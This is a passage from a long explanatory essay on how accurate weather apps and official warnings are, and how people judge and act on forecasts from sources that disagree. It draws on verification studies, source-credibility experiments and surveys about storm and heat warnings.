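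BBC Weather did better in a longer comparison against only the Met Office. The University of Reading's *Met Office vs BBC Weather* (2025) reports early results from 85,000 forecasts for Reading. The Met Office was closer on temperature on 5.4% more occasions, while the BBC was slightly more useful for rain. Most of the time, the two performed about equally well. Their temperature forecasts for the next hour were identical in more than 71% of cases, and their forecasts for five days ahead matched in 57%.

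### Overstating the chance of rain

Some apps have shown rain as more likely than it was. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim studied forecasts for 42 American locations from 2004 to 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Its forecasts between 40% and 90% were much better and could be taken at face value. Part of the same-day gap may come from the method, because the researchers counted rain only from late morning onwards in some time zones. But the average next-day forecast was also too high, at 24.5%, when rain actually fell 21.2% of the time.

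Bickel and Kim suggest that the error came from how the company edited its forecasts, rather than from a preference for erring on the side of rain. Forecasters changed a description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probabilities as little as possible to fit the new words. The software counted any chance of rain up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent.

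The Weather Channel usually avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would read this as an admission of ignorance. But 50% was more than twice the usual frequency of rain, so it was a fairly strong statement.

The official forecasts erred the other way, understating the chance of rain. In winter, the National Weather Service's next-day forecasts gave an average chance of 20%, and it rained 22% of the time. Some of this gap, too, came from how the forecasts were displayed. The agency's website generally left a 10% chance blank, and Bickel and colleagues counted blanks as zero because they thought most users would.

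The British apps also appear to predict rain too often. The University of Reading found in January 2025 that both the Met Office and BBC Weather had predicted rain for 17% of hours, when just under 10% were wet. By the time of Rhodes's article in 2026, they had predicted rain for 17% of hours, and 12% were wet. The university warns that its gauge can miss very light rain that a person would notice.

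The later figures suggest that the apps lean towards rain but don't prove it, partly because Rhodes describes the 17% as the share of the time when the apps rated rain more likely than not. If the chance of rain averaged 60% in those hours and 2% in all others, rain would fall about 12% of the time, and the apps would have no bias.

### More precision than the forecast supports

A phone app can show a forecast for one street at four o'clock next Tuesday. It often does this by taking a forecast for a wider region and estimating a value for the phone's location. This works acceptably for temperature. Meteorologists at the University of Reading say that models can predict large weather patterns a week or more ahead, but that the exact time and place of rain are still hard to predict.

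The number of days a forecast covers can also mislead. In 2019, AccuWeather's longer-range forecast for New York City included a "morning shower" on 17 July. The company's chief executive, Joel Myers, told Digital Trends that the models must have agreed that a shower on that day was most probable in the morning. That is a much weaker claim than "morning shower", because the most probable time for a shower may still be dry. Dan Satterfield, a television meteorologist, called 40-day forecasts "astrology". According to Digital Trends, forecasts are mostly accurate only up to about 10 days ahead.

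The American rain studies show how unreliable the later days of a long forecast can be. From seven days ahead, CustomWeather's forecasts were worse than quoting the long-run average. Its founder explained that the company's data for that range contained no usable rain probabilities, so it had derived them from predicted rainfall totals. At The Weather Channel, human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts beyond six days ahead. In the earlier study, the company's stated chance of rain nine days ahead ranged from 0% to 60%, but it actually rained between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever chance the company had given.

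Fine detail in a forecast can be informative even when it looks absurdly precise. CustomWeather gave probabilities to the nearest percentage point, and for the first few days of the forecast period, rain was usually a little more frequent after a forecast of, say, 43% than after one of 42%.

Some newer apps show forecast uncertainty. *Weathergraph 1.0.378* (Tsai, 2026) describes an app that lines up as many as seven models hour by hour, so users can see how much the forecasts differ. This is better than a single number with no sign of uncertainty, though models that share observations can agree and still be wrong.

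### Dangerous weather

In January 2026, a large winter storm brought snow, ice and extreme cold to much of the United States. Meteorologists told the Associated Press that weather apps are useful in mild weather but least reliable in such a storm. The data change quickly, and a few miles can separate snow from sleet or freezing rain. Smoothing a regional forecast across a map does little harm on a warm, settled day, but in a winter storm it can show the wrong kind of precipitation for a town. Victor Gensini, a meteorologist at Northern Illinois University, said many apps also show precise-looking numbers that imply too much confidence.

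The critics gave expert opinions, not accuracy scores, and some had an interest, including one who runs a subscription service that advertises its human forecasters. The Weather Company replied that apps differ and that its own combines technology with human oversight. The older rain studies partly support the critics, because The Weather Channel's forecasts got markedly worse at the lead time when its forecasters stopped intervening. But that was a week ahead, when forecasting is hard for everyone, and the same forecasters had introduced the bias towards rain at short range.

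An app can have high average accuracy and still be unreliable on dangerous days, because those days are too rare to affect the average much. Suppose one app is right on 90% of 360 ordinary days but only one of five stormy days. Another is right on 88% of the ordinary days and four of the five stormy days. Over the year, the first is right 89.0% of the time and the second 87.9%, so a ranking by average accuracy would place the first app higher even though it is much less reliable in storms.

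Published accuracy figures mostly cover everyday forecasts. According to The Weather Company's *Forecast Watch 2024 Report Key Findings* (2025), the study behind its claim to be the most accurate used 84 measures, all for temperature, cloud, precipitation or wind, and none for warnings. Official services can be just as selective. In its review of winter 2025/26, the Met Office reports that 96% of its next-day maximum temperature forecasts were within 2°C and 89% of its next-day wind speed forecasts were within five knots. It also counts 230 warnings issued or amended, only one of them red, but gives neither a false alarm ratio nor a hit rate for them. In a survey of one Scottish warning area, 90% of people said the warning was useful, which is encouraging but doesn't measure accuracy.

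The reliability of warnings varies widely between hazards, which a single figure for all warnings would not show. An analysis reported in *Researchers advise warning systems and preparation* (2015) found that forecasting and warning systems were generally good for windstorms, heavy rain and river floods, but poor for large hail, extreme thunderstorm gusts and tornadoes. Models have improved since then, but the ranking of hazards may well be the same, because it is harder to predict where small, brief storms will strike than large ones.

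Private warnings are even harder for outsiders to check. Digital Trends noted in 2019 that companies such as AccuWeather kept their more complex forecasts for paying customers, and that AccuWeather had previously issued its own tornado warnings only to businesses. The boat party can safely use any of the better apps to choose between a coat and a jumper. But to decide about the squall, they would need to know how often a storm follows an official warning when the app shows only light rain, which none of these studies measured.

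## How people judge whether a source is credible

The friends planning their boat trip can't look up how often a storm follows when the official warning and the app disagree. They have to judge the two sources by other signs, which psychologists call cues, such as who issued the message, whether the app was right last weekend, or whether a forecaster seems honest. A cue helps only if the sources that show it are more reliable, and otherwise it misleads.

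### The same words under a different name

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the effect of a source's name alone. They gave Yale students short articles on four disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article had two versions with opposite conclusions, and either version could carry the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most distrusted. The submarine article named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

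The main analysis covered 61 students who each read four articles. When an article carried the name of a trusted source, a net 23.0% of readers moved towards its conclusion (those who moved towards it minus those who moved away). When it carried the name of a distrusted source, such as Pravda, the net figure was 6.6%. Yet students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly.

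Discounting Pravda may have been reasonable, since a reader who can't check an article has good reason to consider who wrote it. But the names also affected how students judged an article's reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article and saw a trusted name on it, 72% said the facts justified its conclusion, compared with 37% of those who didn't already agree and saw a distrusted name. If people judge forecasts in the same way, their opinion of a provider will affect how well they think it performs.

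Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared, with a net change of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. According to *Sleeper Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, later research found the effect weaker than first thought, though a 2004 synthesis confirmed it under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about a message as they receive it. The effect might matter for someone who reads a sensational prediction about the coming winter and later forgets where it came from, though it hardly matters for a storm tomorrow.

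The experiment had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether trusted names increased persuasion or distrusted names reduced it.

### Competence and motives

A student might have doubted Pravda on American submarines because its writers knew little about them or because they might lie. The psychologists Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher separate these doubts in a model where people base their trust in a source's competence on how good its advice has been, and their trust in its motives on how similar its values seem to their own.

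Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested the model on 152 London students. The students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and riding a motorbike, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation.

1. The researchers made one adviser much more accurate. Its errors had a standard deviation of 5% of the true risk, compared with 20% for the other. For half the students the better adviser was the government agency, and for the other half it was the consumer organisation.
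2. They gave each adviser a photograph and a short description. One adviser shared the student's answers to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", and the other gave the opposite answers. One was of the student's sex and age group, and the other was not.
3. In 16 learning rounds, students saw the true risk after each estimate. In 16 further rounds they saw only the advice.

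The researchers then scored trust in the better adviser from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equal trust in both. The score based on how close students' estimates came to each adviser's figures was 0.61 when the government agency was better and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. Students also trusted an adviser more if it shared their values, and more if it resembled them in age and sex.

The students took the advisers' competence into account, but far too little. When one adviser's typical error is a quarter of the other's and their errors are independent, the better adviser should get 16 times the weight. In this study, the better adviser had roughly one and a half times the influence. The advisers' values, age and sex also affected trust, even though the researchers had assigned them independently of accuracy.

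Outside the laboratory, shared values can be useful in judging a source. A sailing club that worries about the same dangers as the boat party may issue alerts at a threshold that suits the party. But the party can't tell from the club's values whether events the club gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

Under the model, people may also excuse mistakes by a source whose motives they trust. Twyman and colleagues found no sign of this, as accuracy mattered about as much whether or not the adviser shared the student's values. They also found that ratings understated how well students told the two advisers apart, with scores of only 0.57 and 0.55 on the rating scales. That may be partly because students gave the ratings from memory at the end. In the AI study described earlier, by contrast, ratings changed more than reliance did, so researchers can't apply one standard correction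 to trust ratings.

People may judge a source more by its motives when they have little experience of a hazard. In a survey about electromagnetic fields, Siegrist and colleagues found only a weak link between a source's past performance and people's confidence in its competence. They suspected that people who couldn't judge the performance had judged the motives instead. A later survey only partly supported this: past performance mattered more for a familiar hazard, but the weak link didn't fully reappear for an unfamiliar one. If their suspicion is right, people may judge rain forecasts by experience but rely on their opinion of the government when judging tornado warnings.

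Trust in a weather service may therefore differ by political view, since the service belongs to the state and may seem to share the values of whoever runs it. The evidence for this is indirect. One of the distrusted sources in Hovland and Weiss's experiment was a right-wing columnist hostile to trade unions, whom 17% of students rated trustworthy. The columnist's article on a steel shortage moved readers slightly away from the position it argued for, by a net one reader in 26. Twyman and colleagues asked students whether politics are important, but not which party they supported. Neither experiment can show how large any political divide over storm warnings is.

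### What app users count as accurate

Past accuracy is the most sensible of these cues, if people can observe it. *That's not what my app says* (Vaughn, Sherman-Morris and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 600 people in the United States about how they see their weather apps. Of the 600, 563 used a weather app, 386 of them at least daily.

About 70% of respondents rated their app's accuracy high or very high. Those who rated it more accurate also tended to trust it more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean that the two ratings put people in exactly the same order, and 0 that they were unrelated). Trust was only weakly correlated (−0.22) with how often people noticed big jumps in the forecast. This may be partly because 82.5% chose one of two middle answers, "sometimes" or "seldom", which left little variation to correlate with trust. Still, the stronger link between trust and perceived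 accuracy fits *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, which reports school-closure experiments in which inaccuracy lowered trust more than inconsistency did.

The survey did not measure how accurate any app was, so the 0.77 does not show that accurate apps earn trust. People who trust an app for other reasons may remember its successes, just as the students in Hovland and Weiss's study found more merit in articles attributed to sources they trusted. Or both answers may reflect one general opinion of the app. In either case, the figure could be just as high if all the apps were equally accurate.

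Respondents also rated their own app above weather apps in general, by 3.81 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. This could reflect loyalty, or the ratings could be accurate. If most people use a few good apps, most people's app is better than the average one.

People showed some sense that forecasts are less reliable further ahead. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), their mean confidence fell from 4.07 for one day ahead to 3.54 for three, 3.09 for five, 2.83 for seven and 2.54 for ten. Confidence at ten days may still be too high for rain, since The Weather Channel's older rain forecasts for nine days ahead were already worse than using the long-run average. But respondents were rating the forecast as a whole, and temperature is easier to predict than rain.

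Vaughn and colleagues asked people to recall the last time their weather app forecast rain but it stayed dry where they were. Their judgments depended on whether it had rained nearby.

| Did it rain nearby? | Forecast was accurate | Neither | Forecast was inaccurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes (334 people) | 71.3% | 19.2% | 9.5% |
| No | 26.8% | 4.9% | 68.3% |
| Unsure | 29.3% | 48.4% | 22.3% |

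The 71% seem more generous than many forecasters would expect, and the reason is the area they think a forecast covers. Only 22% of respondents thought an app's forecast was for their specific location, while 52% thought it covered their town. Someone who reads "rain" as "rain somewhere in town" is right to count a shower two streets away as a correct forecast. But that may be too forgiving if the app claimed to forecast for their street.

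The 27% who called the forecast accurate when no rain fell nearby could have been right, because three in ten days with a 70% chance of rain stay dry. To judge the app, they would need to remember the percentages and count the wet days, which hardly anyone does.

Many people also misread the percentages. When the chance of rain was 30%, between 22% and 27% of respondents chose each of the answers that said the figure described how much rain would fall, how long it would last or how heavy it would be. For a 70% chance, fewer than 7% chose each of those answers, and 66% expected rain in most of the area. The researchers counted that last answer as correct, which is debatable because a 70% chance could equally mean that the whole area gets wet on seven such days in ten. People who misread a forecast can judge it wrong when it was right.

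About 56% of respondents were aged 18 to 29, compared with 21% of American adults, and only 2.5% were 60 or over, compared with 30%. The results may therefore not generalize well to older people, who are often at greater risk in extreme weather.

Even careful observers will struggle to learn how well a weather app predicts storms. Someone who checks it daily for a year can compare it with hundreds of days of ordinary weather, but perhaps only five storms. An app that catches only half of all storms will, by luck, catch at least four of the five in about 19% of such years. False alarms are also few and memorable, so they can further distort people's impressions (see the later section on false alarms).

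### Honesty and goodwill

Researchers commonly divide trust into three parts: competence, integrity (the source is honest) and benevolence (the source cares about the listener). Vaughn and colleagues suspect that benevolence matters more for human sources than for apps. Few people wonder whether an app cares about them, though they may well wonder whether the company behind it does.

Honesty is a good sign of reliability when a source has the knowledge and the main danger is exaggeration, but it helps little when the source doesn't know. Forecasters can appear honest by showing uncertainty, and Vaughn and colleagues cite earlier research linking stated chances of rain with higher trust. Whether that trust is deserved depends on how the provider worked out the percentage. CustomWeather appeared just as honest when it gave probabilities for a week ahead as when it gave them for tomorrow, but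 its week-ahead probabilities were less accurate than the long-run frequency of rain.

Goodwill can make a source's warnings less accurate as predictions. A source whose priority is keeping people safe may warn when the chance of harm is small. The boat party, whose threshold is 5%, has good reason to heed such a source. But if the friends take each warning as a prediction that a storm will come, they'll soon decide that the source is incompetent.

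### Familiarity, brand and official status

People can trust an app before they use it. Someone who has watched a television forecaster for years may download the station's app because of that relationship. According to earlier studies that Vaughn and colleagues cite, people also expect an app they chose to download to be more accurate than the one that came with their phone.

These cues have some value. A company with a well-known name has a reputation to lose, and a viewer who has watched one forecaster through many storms has seen some of that forecaster's record. But the name on the screen may not identify the person or computer that made the forecast. For example, a station's app may show automated output that its trusted forecaster never saw.

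Official status is a good guide to who has the duty to warn and which message the emergency services are likely to act on, but it doesn't guarantee the best technology. In KSJD's *Some advice on picking the best weather apps* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Cliff Mass calls the US National Weather Service's global model inferior to the European centre's. He adds that weather professionals don't rely on a single source, so a weaker national model doesn't necessarily mean weaker national warnings.

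A source's official status does not seem to automatically raise or lower people's trust in it. Earlier surveys found that people say they trust consumer organisations more than government agencies. In Twyman and colleagues' experiment, students trusted the more accurate adviser slightly more when it was the government agency than when it was the consumer organisation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

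Weather influencers, who post and stream forecasts on social media, depend heavily on familiarity. Michigan Public's *Weather influencers are going viral. How much should we trust them?* describes Ryan Hall, whose YouTube channel has more than 3 million subscribers. A meteorology student who follows Hall said it was "as if he's sitting in the living room with you". Experts judged Hall's information solid overall, with a few technical omissions. But weather influencers range from accredited meteorologists to amateurs with no scientific background, and viewers may find both equally familiar.

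A source's popularity is a poor guide to its credibility. Gary Lackmann, an atmospheric scientist, said that an influencer can pick the most alarming of several computer models and present it as the forecast. Platforms favour posts that attract attention, and influencers can earn money from those posts. Matthew Cappucci, a meteorologist at the app MyRadar who also posts forecasts online, said that "the most outlandish information" always gains a bigger following than the truth. These are opinions from people who work in the field, and nobody in the report had compared influencers' forecasts with the weather that followed.

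Some local influencers help by spreading official information to people who would never visit a weather service's website. Aaron Scott, who teaches meteorology in Tennessee, thinks the rapport they build can determine whether someone shelters from a tornado. If so, whether familiarity helps or harms people depends on whether the message is sound. Some meteorologists have discussed a certificate for social media forecasters, which would give viewers a sign of credibility based on training, though Scott asks who would decide which forecasters receive it.

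### What people say they use and heed

In *A Change in the Weather*, Vaughn, Sherman-Morris and colleagues (2023) found that more than 75% of respondents used an app for general forecasts. In severe weather, apps and websites were the two leading sources, and 80% of respondents received severe weather notifications on their phones. The app was the most popular source even among older groups. This paper and the later one on trust use the same survey, which had a young sample, so their results aren't independent evidence.

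The answers show where people look for information, which is often not the same as whose judgement they follow. A notification on a commercial app may be an official warning, and a website may be the weather service's own. The answers therefore don't establish that these people prefer companies to the weather service when danger threatens.

Most people say they act on severe official warnings. The Met Office surveyed people after Storm Éowyn in January 2025, the United Kingdom's most powerful windstorm in over a decade. In the area under a red warning, the highest level, 99% had known of the warning, and 95% of those said they took action. In the area under an amber warning for Storm Amy that October, 92% had known of the warning, and 90% of those said they took action. For Amy's warning, 54% said they had heard about it on television, 49% on social media and 39% on radio.

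With heat, however, younger people seem more responsive to warnings than older people. The Met Office issued a red warning for extreme heat covering 24 and 25 June 2026. England also has separate heat-health alerts, which the Met Office issues with the UK Health Security Agency. Met Office research after that summer suggested that people aged 18 to 24 were among the most engaged with weather warnings and advice. PreventionWeb's *Heatwaves* describes older people as less likely to follow safety advice, although they are among those in most danger.

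United Nations University's *UK Heatwave* (2026) reports that seven in ten adults in England had come across a heat-health alert, and that 41% of those did nothing to protect themselves. So only about 41% of all adults came across an alert and acted on it. The survey covered 1,097 adults, according to Global Issues' *‘Warned but not protected’* (2026).

The gap between storms and heat partly reflects differences between the surveys. The storm surveys covered a single dramatic event in the places worst affected. Staying inside counted as action, though many people would stay inside during a gale without any warning. The heat survey covered the whole country. Someone who was young and healthy and had a cool home may also have been right to do nothing about a lower-level alert.

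Distrust of the source was seldom why people didn't act on a warning. The most common reason people gave for ignoring heat alerts was that they didn't think heat put them at risk. In *Can’t act or won’t act?*, Taylor, Siu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,100 people in the United Kingdom about severe weather warnings in general. When people had chosen not to act, 41% said the warning seemed irrelevant and 18% said it seemed inaccurate. Others had no real choice, with 25% reporting difficulty changing their working patterns and 22% reporting difficulty finding somewhere cool in hot weather. A weather service could not solve all these problems by improving its reputation for accuracy.

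Self-reports are good evidence of what people noticed, what they believed and why they think they acted as they did. They are also useful for comparing groups who answered the same question, though some groups may be more inclined than others to give answers that make them look sensible. They are weak evidence of what people did, because people forget and are often reluctant to admit that they ignored a red warning. Like trust ratings, self-reports alone can't show whether people relied on a source too much or too little.

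The same limits apply to the World Risk Poll, an international survey. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *From alert to agency* (2026) reports that 80% of people affected by a disaster in the past five years received at least one warning, but 36% of those warned could not take any action. The share who could act was 37% among people who received one warning, 51% among those who received two and 64% among those who received three.

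The report's recommendation to repeat warnings across channels seems sensible, but the figures don't prove that a third warning helps. People who received three may have lived in richer countries or faced slower disasters, such as a river flood that takes days to arrive, so they would have had more means or time to act even with fewer warnings. The poll's count also doesn't show whether the warnings agreed with each other.

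## What people do when two sources disagree

Three contradictory warnings may leave people worse off than a single warning. Two experiments have tested how people respond when sources disagree, and their results seem to conflict. In a Swiss survey, people who saw mismatched rain warnings were less inclined to protect themselves, while in an American laboratory task, students who saw mismatched snow forecasts became more cautious.

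### A birthday party by the lake

Weyrich ran the Swiss experiment with Anna Scolobig and Anthony Patt in May 2018, six months after the four providers had issued widely differing warnings for Lake Lugano. They recruited 1,335 people in German-speaking Switzerland through an online panel. They excluded 140 who had answered implausibly fast or had imagined themselves at home instead of at the lake, which left 1,195.

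Respondents imagined that they had spent months planning a birthday barbecue on the shore of Lake Lugano. At seven on Friday evening they saw two rain warnings for the weekend, each with a map and a short text. The first warning was the same for everyone. Its map used a three-level colour scale, and its text predicted up to 100 mm of rain in 24 hours, or up to 120 mm in the south of the region, where the party would be. Each respondent saw one of four versions of the second warning, chosen at random. Respondents then rated several statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

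| Second warning | "I would cancel" | "I would look for more information" | "The warnings are in agreement" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same type of map, 90–120 mm | 3.88 | 3.20 | 3.89 |
| Five-level map, 90–120 mm | 3.70 | 3.46 | 3.30 |
| Same type of map, 50–100 mm | 3.78 | 3.39 | 3.18 |
| Five-level map, 70 mm | 3.56 | 3.63 | 2.51 |

People who saw the most mismatched pair were less inclined to cancel than people who saw the matching pair, though they still leaned towards cancelling. They were also more inclined to look for further information. The difference in inclination to cancel was modest, at 0.32 points, or about a third of the standard deviation.

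Across the four versions, changing the map lowered the intention to cancel more than predicting less rain did, by about 0.20 points on average compared with 0.12. Changing the map lowered it by 0.18 points when the predicted rain was the same and by 0.22 when it wasn't. Predicting less rain lowered it by 0.10 when the maps matched and by 0.14 when they didn't. The map's effect is well beyond what chance would produce. The effect of predicting less rain is probably real but less certain, since a rough calculation from the published figures puts it at about twice its standard error.

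Respondents also saw disagreement where there was hardly any. When two warnings predicted the same rain on different maps, people rated their agreement at 3.30, barely higher than the 3.18 they gave when the warnings predicted different amounts of rain on matching maps. Users of the real Swiss providers, whose colour scales differ, may well make the same mistake.

Two of the study's other measures are less reliable. The researchers report that confusion rose with inconsistency, but they measured confusion as the gap between a person's ratings of the two warnings, so someone who clearly preferred one warning would score as confused. They also report that warnings became steadily harder to understand as inconsistency grew, but the averages printed in the thesis, in table order, are 4.21, 3.76, 3.63 and 3.97, which do not fall steadily. Differences that large would also have produced a test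 statistic about five times the one reported, so at least one average is probably a misprint.

### Which warning people said they relied on

After respondents had decided, the researchers asked which warning they had relied on. When the warnings matched, 79% said they had relied on both. This fell to 56% when only the maps differed, 62% when only the rain differed and 51% when both differed. Most of the others named the first warning. When both the maps and the rain differed, 42% said they had relied on the first warning and 8% on the second.

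The researchers suggest that people chose the more severe warning to be on the safe side and preferred the simpler three-level map. Either could be true, but the warning that predicted more rain was also always labelled A and shown first. Even when the warnings matched, 13% chose the first and 8% the second, so position may have had some effect. When only the maps differed, 33% chose the first and 10% the second, although both predicted the same rain. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to swap the order of the warnings for half of the respondents.

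These answers are also hard to reconcile with the fall in intentions to cancel. People who relied only on the severe warning had as much reason to cancel as people who saw two severe warnings, so if few people relied on the milder one, it is unclear why intentions fell.

People may have been postponing the decision. The survey asked separately about cancelling and searching, so someone who planned to check again on Saturday morning might hesitate to agree with "I would cancel". The averages fit this explanation, because the four groups rank in the opposite order on the two questions. But the averages can't show whether the people who wanted to search were the ones who hesitated to cancel.

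### Two snow forecasts for a school

Su and colleagues asked 349 psychology students at the University of Washington, whose average age was under 19, to decide whether a school should close because of snow. Each student made 24 of these decisions and could not postpone any of them. As in the earlier school example, students lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open in heavy snow (six inches or more). They began with 120 points and earned a dollar for every 4 points they had above 72 at the end.

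Each time, they saw forecasts from two providers with invented names, such as TruWeather and SkyWatch. They estimated the snowfall, rated their trust in each forecast, made their decision and rated their confidence in it. Then they learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust again.

The researchers analysed 16 of the 24 decisions. In half of these, the two forecasts were identical. In the other half, they differed by two inches and fell on opposite sides of the six-inch line, for example at five and seven inches. The researchers analysed trust in only one of the two forecasters. That forecaster's predictions were exactly right half the time. The rest were off by two inches and always on the wrong side of the line. The other eight decisions were easier, and the researchers included them to stop students from noticing the pattern.

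Before students knew the outcome, disagreement between the sources lowered their trust slightly, from 3.11 to 2.95 on a six-point scale. Once they knew it, the forecast's accuracy had an effect about seven times as large. Trust averaged 3.51 after an accurate forecast and 2.40 after an inaccurate one.

When the forecaster was wrong, students trusted it a little more if the other forecaster had disagreed (2.49) than if both had made the same mistake (2.31). This is surprising because the other forecaster had been exactly right in every such disagreement, and one might expect that contrast to lower trust. Su and colleagues suggest that disagreement had prepared students for an error. Students did expect a wider range of outcomes when the forecasts differed. The gap between the least and the most snow that wouldn't surprise them was 3.18 inches, compared with 2.71 when the forecasts matched.

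Disagreement also made students less confident in their decisions, as it had in earlier experiments with disagreeing financial experts. It made them more cautious too. They closed the school 63% of the time when the forecasts disagreed, compared with 57% when the forecasts agreed. Higher snowfall estimates explain little of this difference, because when the forecasts disagreed, students' estimates averaged only 0.04 inches (about a millimetre) above the midpoint between them.

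### Whether the extra caution was justified

In the 16 analysed decisions, the students' best policy was to close every time. The payoffs made closing worthwhile whenever the chance of at least six inches of snow was above one third, and that much snow fell exactly half the time, whether both forecasts were high, both were low or they disagreed.

In four of the eight easier decisions, both forecasts were at least eight inches, and heavy snow always followed. In the other four, both were three inches or less, and heavy snow never followed. A student who knew all this would have stayed open only on those last four occasions and finished with 80 points. A student who always closed, or who closed whenever the analysed forecaster predicted six inches or more, would have finished with 72. The average student finished with 72.28, and only about 30% earned any money.

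On this measure, students gained almost nothing from the forecasts. But they could hardly have known at the start that a forecast near the line was no more useful than a coin toss, and they had only 24 decisions in which to learn it. The instructions may also have misled them. Students were told to close if they expected six inches or more, but the payoffs rewarded closing once the chance of that reached one-third. Most followed the instructions, closing 90% of the time when their own estimate reached six inches and 28% of the time when it didn't.

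Closing more often after disagreement therefore helped, but only slightly. An increase of six percentage points over eight disagreements is about half an extra closure per student, worth about half a point. Closing more often when both forecasts showed five inches would have helped just as much, because disagreement gave no extra information about the risk in this task, although students had no way of knowing that.

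### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Much of the conflict between the studies arises because they compared disagreement with different baselines. The Swiss survey used two matching severe warnings, so a disagreement about rain also made one of the warnings milder. In the American experiment, the matching forecasts were both low as often as they were both high.

Disagreement between forecasts can seem to make people more or less cautious, depending on which agreeing forecasts it is compared with. Suppose students closed the school 90% of the time when both forecasts were at least six inches, 24% of the time when both were lower, and 63% of the time when the forecasts disagreed. Closures would average 57% when the forecasts agreed, so disagreement would seem to make students more cautious. But a researcher who tested only disagreements and pairs of high forecasts would see closures fall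 from 90% to 63%, and might conclude that disagreement makes people less cautious. These figures are invented, because Su and colleagues don't report closures separately for high and low pairs, but they are probably not far off, since students' decisions closely followed their own estimates.

Both results are consistent with the idea that people who see one high and one low forecast respond somewhere between the two. In the American task, they leaned a little towards caution.

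On this account, some of the fall in the Swiss survey may have been reasonable. A second warning of 50–100 mm is evidence that 120 mm of rain, and therefore a dangerous flood, is less likely. But it gives little reason to go ahead with a barbecue, and several respondents commented that even the lower amount of rain would spoil one. The survey had no outcomes and no stated costs, so there is no way to tell which group's intentions were closest to the right decision.

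Intentions also fell when only the maps differed, which a milder second warning can't explain. In the American experiment, all forecasts used inches and the same format, so students had no such mismatch to react to. Perhaps the Swiss respondents took different colours as a sign that the providers disagreed, or a five-level scale made the same rain look less extreme. Weyrich found that people with no experience of warnings rated the two warnings further apart when the maps differed than when the rain amounts did, which suggests that unfamiliarity contributed to the effect.

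The two studies also gave people different ways to deal with doubt. Swiss respondents could plan to look for more information. Students had to open or close the school without a third forecast to consult, and they knew that a missed storm would lose them three times as many points as an unnecessary closure, so doubt was a reason to close. If closing had lost them 6 points and a missed storm 2, disagreement might well have led to fewer closures. The Swiss scenario didn't describe the consequences of a wrong decision, and the most vivid loss in it was the party.

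The payment probably mattered less than the stated costs, since even a score of 80 would have earned a student only two dollars. But imagined choices can mislead. In another survey, Weyrich and colleagues found that people were more likely to say they would protect themselves if a warning described a storm's likely impacts as well as its strength. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports their later field experiment, which used real wind warnings sent through a Swiss weather app. There, describing the impacts made no difference to what people did. The effect of mismatched warnings could also shrink outside a survey. Weyrich would like to see it tested with real warnings, but points out that forecasters would have to send people different messages during a dangerous event.

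Another difference is that the students saw the outcome after each decision, while the Swiss respondents never did. This feedback strongly affected trust, but there is less sign that it produced the extra caution. Half the students saw disagreements from the same pair of providers several times in a row, which should have made any lesson easier to learn. Their final scores were almost the same as those of students who saw disagreements mixed with agreements (72.48 and 72.08). This is only weak evidence against feedback as the cause, because the experiment had no group without feedback.

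### Looking for another opinion

People who are unsure about the weather often check another source. About 80% of the Swiss survey respondents regularly looked at weather information, and 65% of those used more than one provider. They compared providers most often before outdoor activities. The survey's percentages imply that about 13% of all respondents remembered receiving contradictory warnings from different providers about the same event.

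The people most inclined to look for more information tended to be younger, to see severe weather as a greater threat, and to use several providers already. Those who saw severe weather as a greater threat were also more inclined to cancel the party.

A further search is useful only if it could change the decision. In the invented record from earlier, there were 42 days with an official warning when the app showed light rain, and a storm came on 6 of them (14%). Suppose the friends check another app, which shows a storm on 70% of the stormy days in this group and on 20% of the calm ones.

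- If it shows no storm, that leaves on average 1.8 stormy days and 28.8 calm ones, and the probability falls to about 6%.
- If it shows a storm, that leaves 4.2 stormy days and 7.2 calm ones, and the probability rises to about 37%.

The friends should cancel at any risk above 5%, so they should cancel whatever this app shows and gain nothing by checking it. The school's threshold is one third, so it should stay open at 14% but close at 37%, which makes the app worth checking. Even this overstates the value of checking, because it assumes that the new app makes its mistakes independently of the other two sources, which is unlikely if they share data.

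People can also keep checking sources until one gives the answer they want. In the invented record, the app missed a third of the storms that had an official warning. If the friends checked three apps with that miss rate, and the apps' errors were independent, at least one would show light rain on 70% of those stormy days, so friends who wanted to go sailing could usually find an app that supported them. The figure would be lower if the apps shared data, but a reassuring forecast found this way would still be much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

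Searching also takes time. On a Friday evening, the boat party loses little by waiting for Saturday's forecast, and may learn a lot. During a tornado warning, people may have only minutes to reach shelter, and they often look for the tornado itself to confirm the warning. Television coverage can encourage this. Balentine, Sherman-Morris and colleagues (2024) describe meteorologists who tell viewers to take shelter but also ask them to send in photos or videos of the tornado, or who broadcast footage of someone who hasn't sheltered. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which people tried to see the tornado before they sheltered.

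People don't always check more when a threat is urgent. In the Swiss field experiment with real wind warnings, people were more likely to act when there was less time between the warning and the storm. The researchers think fear was the reason. People who were warned late may instead have acted because they could already hear the wind, which confirmed the warning.

### When one of the sources is official

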